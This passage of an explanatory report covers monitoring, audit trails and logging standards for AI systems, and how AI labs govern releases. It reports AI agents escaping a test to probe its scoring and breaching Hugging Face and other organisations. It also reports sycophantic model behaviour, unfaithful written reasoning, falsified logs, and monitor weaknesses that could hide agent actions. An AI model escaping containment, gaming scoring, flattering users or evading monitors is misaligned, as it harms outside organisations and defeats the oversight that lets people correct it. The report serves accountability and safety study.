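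A company's internal reviews can fail in the same way if each owner decides whether their own system is important enough to need one. Someone outside the team should make that decision, and the company should keep a list of exempt systems with the reasons, so that an auditor can check a few of the exemptions.

### Box-ticking and continuous monitoring

These results and Knight Capital's yearly review of its trading controls support the criticism that periodic reviews can become box-ticking. Continuous monitoring seems an obvious alternative, because software can test a system every night instead of once a year.

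Running 800 stored invoices through the system each night takes little effort, since a program can compare the system's answers with the stored correct ones. This test can reveal a supplier's change within a day if the invoices include cases it affects. The test will miss a change in a tax rate, because the stored answers will be as outdated as the system's.

To detect a rise in the error rate, a person has to check new invoices against current rules. Suppose she checks 100 a day and raises an alarm when four or more are wrong. At the usual error rate of 1%, she will raise about five false alarms in a 250-day working year. If the rate rises to 5%, she has a 74% chance of noticing on any one day. If it rises only to 2%, the chance is 14% a day, and she will take about seven working days on average to notice. That is far better than three months, but at five minutes an invoice, the checking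 is a full-time job.

Monitoring also needs a dedicated owner, with the authority to pause the system and the time to investigate. Alerts can go unread, as at Knight, or fail unnoticed, as at Citigroup, so someone has to decide which readings trigger an alarm, respond to alarms, including at night, and notice when the readings stop arriving.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts treated several of these points as open research questions. The questions include when a single certification is enough, who watches for gradual changes after launch, who may withdraw approval, and what evidence should justify restoring it. The paper doesn't test any answers.

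Monitoring can replace much of the testing in a periodic review, but it covers only what someone chose to measure. A dashboard of error rates won't show that the owner has left, that staff use the system for a new purpose, or that the system has permissions it no longer needs. It is reasonable to review these every few months because they usually change slowly.

The review should also cover the monitoring. The reviewer can feed the monitor a batch of known errors and check whether an alarm goes off, who receives it and how long that person takes to pause the system. If the alarm goes to someone who has left the company, the company has had no working monitor since that person left.

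## Audit trails

Pausing a faulty system prevents new errors, but the company still has to find the cause and every output the fault has already corrupted. An audit trail makes both possible. The software has to record it as the work happens, because nobody can reconstruct months later which version of a document the model used.

### The record of one payment

In an earlier example, a model wrote 14-day payment terms into a supplier's record although the contract allowed 30. Suppose the supplier is called Hartley. The audit trail for one of the resulting payments might contain this record:

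| Field | Entry | What it helps to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference and time | Payment 102, 14 March, 10:42:07 | Which output this is |
| Input | Invoice 8831 from Hartley, dated 10 March, £412, as received | Whether the invoice itself was wrong |
| Source documents | Order 2207, version 1; Hartley's supplier record, version 6 | What information the model worked from |
| Model | Name, dated version and settings | Whether the supplier has changed it since |
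| Instructions | Payment instructions, version 31 | Whether a change of wording caused the error |
| Tool calls | Read the order and the supplier record; scheduled £412 to the account ending 7716 | What the software did, and to whom |
| Output | Pay £412 on 24 March | What the model decided |
| Approver | Head of accounts payable approved the £500 limit on 5 January; nobody checked this payment | On whose authority it went out |
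| Later use | Paid on 24 March; included in cash forecast 104 | What else needs correcting |

The version numbers are essential. If an entry gave only the name of the supplier record, an investigator who looked it up after a clerk had corrected Hartley's terms would see only the corrected version, and the payment would make no sense. The company therefore has to archive old versions, including wiki pages that an expiry rule has removed from the search.

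Each action also has to lead back to a person. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identification and consider it essential for holding anyone liable. It becomes difficult when an agent starts other agents that disappear after finishing their work. Each new agent has to carry the first agent's reference number, or the trail will end at a program that no longer exists.

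Records of human involvement are often less detailed than records of the software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mainly record events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. An entry such as "approved at 10:42" doesn't show whether the approver saw the contract. Recording which documents she opened would help, though it wouldn't prove that she read them.

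Storage is usually cheap. If each record takes 20 kilobytes, 40,000 invoices a day produce about 200 gigabytes in a working year, which fits on one ordinary disk. It takes more work to get the AI software, the accounts system and the bank transfer to use the same reference number, because different teams or suppliers often run them.

### Searching backwards and forwards

Suppose the cash manager notices that the company paid Hartley 16 days early. She opens record 102 and looks for the source of the 14-day terms. The order doesn't mention payment terms, but version 6 of the supplier record does. Its history, or data lineage, shows that a model summarising a phone call changed 30 days to 14. The payment software followed the record correctly, so replacing the software would not have solved the problem.

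She now has to search forwards, from the bad source to every output that used it. A food company does the same in a product recall when it traces a contaminated ingredient to every batch that contains it and every shop that received one. Suppose the audit trail includes these records:

| Record | Output | Sources used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | Payment to Hartley, February | Hartley's supplier record, version 5 |
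| 102 | Payment to Hartley, March | Hartley's supplier record, version 6 |
| 103 | Payment to Orbis, March | Orbis's supplier record, version 2 |
| 104 | Cash forecast | Records 102 and 103 |
| 105 | Note to the finance director on borrowing | Record 104 |
| 106 | Payment to Hartley, May | Hartley's supplier record, version 7 |

A search for version 6 finds payment 102. A search for outputs that used payment 102 finds the forecast, and a third search finds the note to the finance director. No other output used the note, so the cash manager has three outputs to examine. If she had searched for Hartley's name instead, she would have found two correct payments and missed the forecast and the note.

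Forward searches usually return too many outputs, because the trail records which documents the model received but not which ones affected its answer. If an assistant had the old wiki page on disputes in its prompt for 2,000 answers, perhaps only 300 concerned the deadline. Forward searches also miss uses outside the trail, such as a clerk copying Hartley's terms into her own spreadsheet.

### PROV and the logging standards

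Both searches depend on every program recording its links in a compatible way. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a common model called PROV in 2013. It has three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing such as a document or a payment instruction, an *activity* is something that uses or produces entities, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. "Agent" in PROV therefore covers more than AI agents.

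In PROV's terms, scheduling payment 102 is an activity that used version 6 of the supplier record and generated a payment instruction. The software carried out the activity on behalf of the head of accounts payable. A program can trace these links back to a cause or forward to later uses. PROV provides the vocabulary, but each organisation has to decide what to record and how to check it.

Newer standards deal with AI specifically. ISO, the international standards body, says ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers similar topics. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that both support the AI Act's logging rules and that neither was final in June. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in September the international standard was at the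 final-draft stage and the European one was awaiting approval.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is also working on how AI agents prove their identity and authority. Zhao points out that the IETF's September 2026 draft requires audit records to include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. A payment agent could meet that minimum by logging "schedule payment" without the bank account. OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends logging the details too.

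### Hash chains

The IETF draft would also require "tamper-evident" audit records, in which later changes are detectable. Software often achieves this with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that it calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one digit of the data produces a completely different hash. Linking the hashes into a chain takes three steps:

1. The software writes record 101 and calculates its hash.
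2. It copies that hash into record 102, calculates a new hash from the whole of record 102, and does the same for every later record.
3. To check the chain, a program recalculates all the hashes from the beginning. If someone has changed record 101, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 102.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, also numbers each entry, so the check can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

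A person who controls the whole log can defeat this check by changing one record and recalculating every hash after it. They can also delete the last 50 records, because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The company can detect both kinds of tampering by sending the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside auditor every evening. Anyone who later rewrites that day's records will produce a hash that doesn't match the auditor's. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single operator controls, for the same purpose.

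A hash chain doesn't show that a log entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* using aider, an AI coding tool. They added a hash chain to aider's log and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

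Records can also be incomplete when nobody has deliberately changed them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, another coding tool, as its developers released it. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the tool rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the logs showed no sign that anything was missing. Of 365 unaltered records from five tools, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

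### A second, independent record

People and AI models are poor at spotting such faults by reading the log. Dai and colleagues made one careful change in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. The AI model that was best at telling altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A majority vote of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

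The researchers then recorded what passed between each tool and its model in a second log that the tool could not write to. A program compared this log with the tool's own record to find entries that were missing from the record or invented. In one set of tests, with the rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests covered only coding tasks, and no independent team appears to have repeated them.

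Zhao gives a logical reason why the second record is necessary. Suppose an agent's own log shows two emails, both sent with permission. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a third email without permission and left it out, so nobody can establish from that log alone that every email had permission. If the permission records are complete, finding one unauthorised email would disprove the claim, but proving it requires evidence that nothing is missing from the log.

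Zhao also gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the mail server's log shows that the email went out. But the complete log of a separate authorisation server contains no permission for it, so the email broke the firm's policy. For another email, the firm has lost the authorisation log for that hour. Zhao treats that case as undecidable because the permission may have existed without its record surviving.

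A company that pays suppliers already has a second record of those payments at its bank. Comparing the bank's record with the audit trail every day reveals payments missing from the trail and entries for payments that never happened. An assistant's answers to clerks have no second record unless the company adds one. It could send the answers through a separate program that keeps its own copy, or ask the model's supplier for records. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the model supplier's stored copies matched the second log exactly.

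### Repeating the question

An investigator who finds a strange answer will want to rerun the same input, but a language model may answer differently even when random word choice is turned off. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times with random word choice off and got 80 different answers.

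The variation came from rounding. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. Occasionally this changes a word in the answer, and the text after it changes too. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote parts of the software so that all 1,000 answers were identical, but this slowed generation. Customers of a hosted model usually can't make that change, and they can't repeat the question after the supplier retires the model.

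Rerunning a case is still useful if the investigator treats it as an experiment. Suppose she runs Hartley's invoice 50 times with version 6 of the supplier record, and the software pays early in 48 runs. She then changes only the payment terms to 30 days, and the software pays on time in all 50 new runs. That is strong evidence that the terms caused the error. She can run this test only because the audit trail preserved the other inputs.

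### The model's own explanation

Asking the model for its reasons and logging them could save this effort, but many explanations contain nothing an auditor can check. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) recommends keeping reasoning records alongside inputs, policies and human approvals. In its illustrative log of an email agent, the model explains that it is time to ask a person for approval because an earlier entry shows that the email is ready. An auditor can check that explanation against the earlier entry.

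In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Otherwise, the written reasoning looked like an ordinary solution. If a similar model paid Hartley early because of a remark in the supplier's email, it might give the order's terms as its reason.

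METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported more encouraging results in August 2025. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the written reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used the hint. Written reasons may therefore be more informative about long calculations than about quick judgements. Both studies used models that suppliers have since replaced, so their percentages may not apply to current models.

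More recent evidence suggests that readers trust an agent's account too readily. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine agents' records and identify which quotations in them had support beyond the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of quotations with such support by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. An audit trail should therefore label explanations as model output and keep them separate from what other systems recorded.

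### Retention and personal data

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The Act's logging duties will apply to these systems from December 2027 at the earliest. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

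For other high-risk uses, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as whether a person approved every decision. A system could therefore log a great deal without recording what is needed to settle that claim.

Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

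The six-month minimum for keeping records can be too short. Someone rejected by a hiring tool in January may not learn until September that other applicants had the same experience. By then, a company that kept records only for the minimum period would have deleted the evidence. Each organisation can set a better period by taking the longest time a complaint usually takes to arrive and adding the time it needs to investigate.

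Keeping every record for years creates privacy risks. The audit trail for a benefits system contains claimants' incomes and illnesses, so it becomes a second copy of a sensitive database, one that engineers can often read. It also records how staff work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research showing that record-keeping for accountability can raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance.

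Deleting old entries would break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the personal content and calculating the chain from a fingerprint of that content and the decision. After the retention period, the software erases the encrypted content and keeps the rest. The company can still prove that it refused a claim on 4 May, but it can no longer trace the refusal back to the documents behind it.

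### Logs that nobody reads

Spending one minute on each record from a day's 40,000 invoices would take 667 hours, so the company has to rely on programs to search for known problems and on people to examine samples and alarms. An accurate warning is useless if reading it isn't part of anyone's job, as happened with Knight Capital's 97 unread emails.

A process owner can test the audit trail with regular drills. Once a month, someone from outside the team could pick ten outputs and trace each to its sources, then pick one old document and find everything that used it. If that second search takes three days, a real recall would take at least that long.

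A usable log also needs someone who can act on what it reveals. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's actions, two showed ways to recover from a wrong action, and one showed a way for affected people to challenge it. The sample was not representative and undisclosed controls may exist, but outsiders would have found it much easier to learn from these documents what an agent could record than how to get a mistake corrected.

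### The Post Office Horizon case

The UK Post Office's Horizon system kept extensive records, but they did little to protect the people it wrongly implicated. Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu ran it for the Post Office, which began introducing it in 1999 in branches run mostly by self-employed subpostmasters. When a branch had less cash than Horizon's figures implied, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and in many cases prosecuted them. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

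Fujitsu kept an archive of branch transactions, and its support staff kept a log of known errors. In the 2019 "Horizon Issues" judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs could create apparent shortfalls and had done so. He also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert transactions into branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some of these could look like the subpostmaster's own. Someone relying on an intact archive could therefore still blame the wrong person.

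Subpostmasters could not search the archive. The Post Office could request extracts from Fujitsu, but in many cases there was no sign that it had obtained them before prosecuting. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose evidence of its faults. The court concluded that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss and left the accused to prove otherwise, and it quashed 39 convictions.

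Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. To challenge that presumption, a subpostmaster needed records that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled.

In 2010, staff searched for the branches affected by one Horizon bug and found about 60. The High Court later examined notes from a meeting about the bug, which included a warning that telling the branches might affect legal cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's data.

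Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He concluded that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". An Act of Parliament passed in May 2024 had already quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

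A company that accuses a supplier or employee on the basis of an AI system's records can avoid repeating this imbalance. It can give the accused the full records of the disputed transactions and the list of faults known at the time, and pay for an independent expert to examine both before it demands any money.

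## How AI laboratories apply these controls to themselves

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. A wrong decision can affect every organisation that uses the model. Both laboratories have approvers, written evidence and regular reviews, much like a company that lets software pay its invoices. But the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during tests, before any release decision was due.

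### Who approves a release

The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025. Both deal with severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, not everyday errors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | A risk report on tests, safeguards and remaining risk | Reports on the model's capabilities and on its safeguards |
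| Advice | Comments from staff and usually from outside experts | A recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Role of the board | Receives the decision, and must approve it in one special case | A board committee oversees the decision |
| Renewal | A new risk report every three to six months | A decision at least every six months on whether to update its reports |

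Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer and the chief executive judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors and have no financial stake in the company.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. A company under commercial pressure could use that argument to justify almost any release, so it makes sense to require extra approval.

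Outside review usually comes after the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and they have 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive more than five weeks after the board receives the report. Anthropic says it wants to move this review earlier. It requires a full outside review only if the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has sharply accelerated AI progress. Otherwise, the Trust can request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

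A model released just after a risk report's cut-off date could also wait almost seven months for its first report, because the cut-off may fall up to 30 days before publication and the next report may come six months after that. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner if a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. The company itself decides whether a model meets that test, just as New York employers judge whether their own hiring tools need an audit.

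At OpenAI, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule leadership. Delaware's attorney general said in October 2025 that the committee has the power to require safety measures, up to halting a release. The committee is part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which has since added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the committee.

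The six-month interval comes from Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account of how OpenAI complies with EU and Californian rules. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training or new connections to other systems increase the model's risk. But deciding not to update a report is a weaker control than re-certification, because nobody has to decide again that the model may stay in use.

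The people responsible for these procedures can also change. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its work to other groups. This doesn't necessarily weaken the work, but each duty needs a new owner who knows about it.

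### Approval before training continues

OpenAI's framework uses two main risk levels. At "High", OpenAI may not release a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards during development. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

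Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any major reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, so it may take thousands of actions before anyone considers releasing it. Ideally, the documents would form a *safety case*, an organised, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI describes them as a goal and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI, because new abilities emerge in complex ways.

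OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves unclear which ones reach it. OpenAI said in August that it was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one by the end of November.

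### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. It was overly agreeable: it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it later that month. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published a week after the release, explains how the company had approved the update.

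Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experts to try the model and gave it to a small share of users. The test scores were good, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company gave the good results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

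OpenAI tried the model with real users in a staged release, like giving new invoice software 5% of the work first. The trial did not reveal that the model pleased users too much, because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so the fault could improve the results. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the training and the trial both depended partly on whether users were pleased.

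By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. The fault had been public for about four days, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. An expert's doubt can now stop a launch, but only if someone senior accepts it. OpenAI has since held back a more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This shows that OpenAI's process can stop a release, but not whether the 2025 change was the reason.

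### Tests that reached other organisations

Laboratories test whether their models can break into computers, normally on isolated practice networks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Models from Meta and Google also reached outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and a contractor ran some of the tests.

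"Misconfigured" describes the fault but not who should have found it. A laboratory that hires a contractor knows what its model can do and can switch it off, while the contractor may know the practice network better and control its connections. Each can assume the other has checked the boundary. The outside organisation can't check anything because it doesn't know the test exists.

Such a test needs one process owner with authority over both the model and the network. That person should probably work for the laboratory, which chose to run the test and knows most about the model. The contract can require the contractor to build the network and report faults, but the process owner would still approve the start of the test and be able to stop it without the contractor's help.

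The owner can also test the boundary before connecting a model, by sending a harmless request to an outside address and confirming that the request fails. OpenAI now runs a more demanding version of this test on its own research systems. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to get past the boundary.

### The Hugging Face incident

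In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

The records allowed a detailed reconstruction of the attack. On 26 August, more than six weeks after it, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

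Reading such records is slow. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the three outside investigators had six days on site. Reading 70,000 items at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, roughly eight times the hours three people work in six eight-hour days. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' findings often left out key details or were wrong.

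OpenAI has since tried to catch such problems as they happen. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators can read the full record and alert a person. When OpenAI replayed the July records through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

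That result is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood. An incident on 20 September is better evidence, because the system had to detect it live. A model in training reached the internet through a network fault. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also built a central control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds, without relying on a separate off switch in each project. At September's speeds, detecting a problem and starting a review would take up to 18 minutes, so a faster stop control would save little additional time.

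The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal systems between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. An investigator relying on the monitoring records could then have concluded that nothing had happened. The review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

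### The Medicare access

OpenAI's agents also gained access to an Australian government website connected with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face incident. The access happened in June, OpenAI found it in August, and reports followed in September.

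OpenAI took more than a month to find the access, even if it happened on the last day of June and OpenAI found it on the first day of August. A control that works within 35 seconds doesn't help until someone knows there is something to stop. The delay also left the website's operators without a warning from OpenAI, the company best placed to give one.

These dates are a reason to search old records again after a serious incident. Once a company finds an agent acting outside its limits, it knows what behaviour to look for in earlier tests. Knight Capital did not do this kind of search after its 2011 loss.

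### OpenAI's outside assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI could tell | OpenAI approves which employees it may speak to freely |
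| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The time available also varies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

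Many researchers think this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

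Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about what they tell the assessors.

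The new terms improve on the summer pilot in one respect. In the pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently say what the company had removed. Apollo can now explain publicly how any deletions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

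None of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. In a bank, internal audit does this. The assessors may find that a model is dangerous without learning whether the right person approved it or whether leadership ignored advice to stop.

Under its policy, Anthropic hires a third party about once a year to examine whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the company's decisions were good, so the review could miss a serious gap, as Knight's yearly review did.

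### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

OpenAI links its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that limits its auditor's access breaks a public promise but not a law.

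Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. A legal duty makes an audit harder to cancel when a release is urgent, but a yearly audit is still slow compared with the incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, so an auditor would probably see it only in the records. An audit would probably help most by testing whether the company's own monitoring finds planted incidents in time.

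Courts may become another outside check. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI puts growth and speed before safety. No court has tested these claims yet. A lawsuit comes too late to prevent the incidents it concerns, but it can force a company to hand over records that an invited assessor would not see.

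### Can a company bind itself?

Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its policy. It argues that if a careful company pauses and its rivals do not, the least careful company sets the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to plan for.

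Some commitments to delay remain. Anthropic promises to wait if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon. It would wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It also promises to match its closest rivals if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained their risks. Neither promise applies when a rival with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause then.

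In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, prefers honesty about these limits to promises that a company won't keep, and welcomes the risk reports. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a similar doubt about OpenAI. It objects that the 2025 framework doesn't specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first says publicly that it is doing so.

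In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest round of model evaluations three days after a three-month limit it had set itself. It then extended the limit to six months. It said the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which may well be right. A supplier who missed a customer's deadline could make the same argument, but would need the customer's agreement to extend it.

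The pauses of 2026 are evidence that voluntary rules, or at least the people applying them, can stop work for days or weeks. OpenAI says it stopped training its most capable models even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. But it did so after a public attack and while politicians were demanding answers, so its pause doesn't show what a laboratory would do if only its own staff knew of a problem. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

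Both companies now want rules that also bind their competitors. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared standards that would require a company to prove its safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability. OpenAI has left open who would enforce the standards and what role governments would have.

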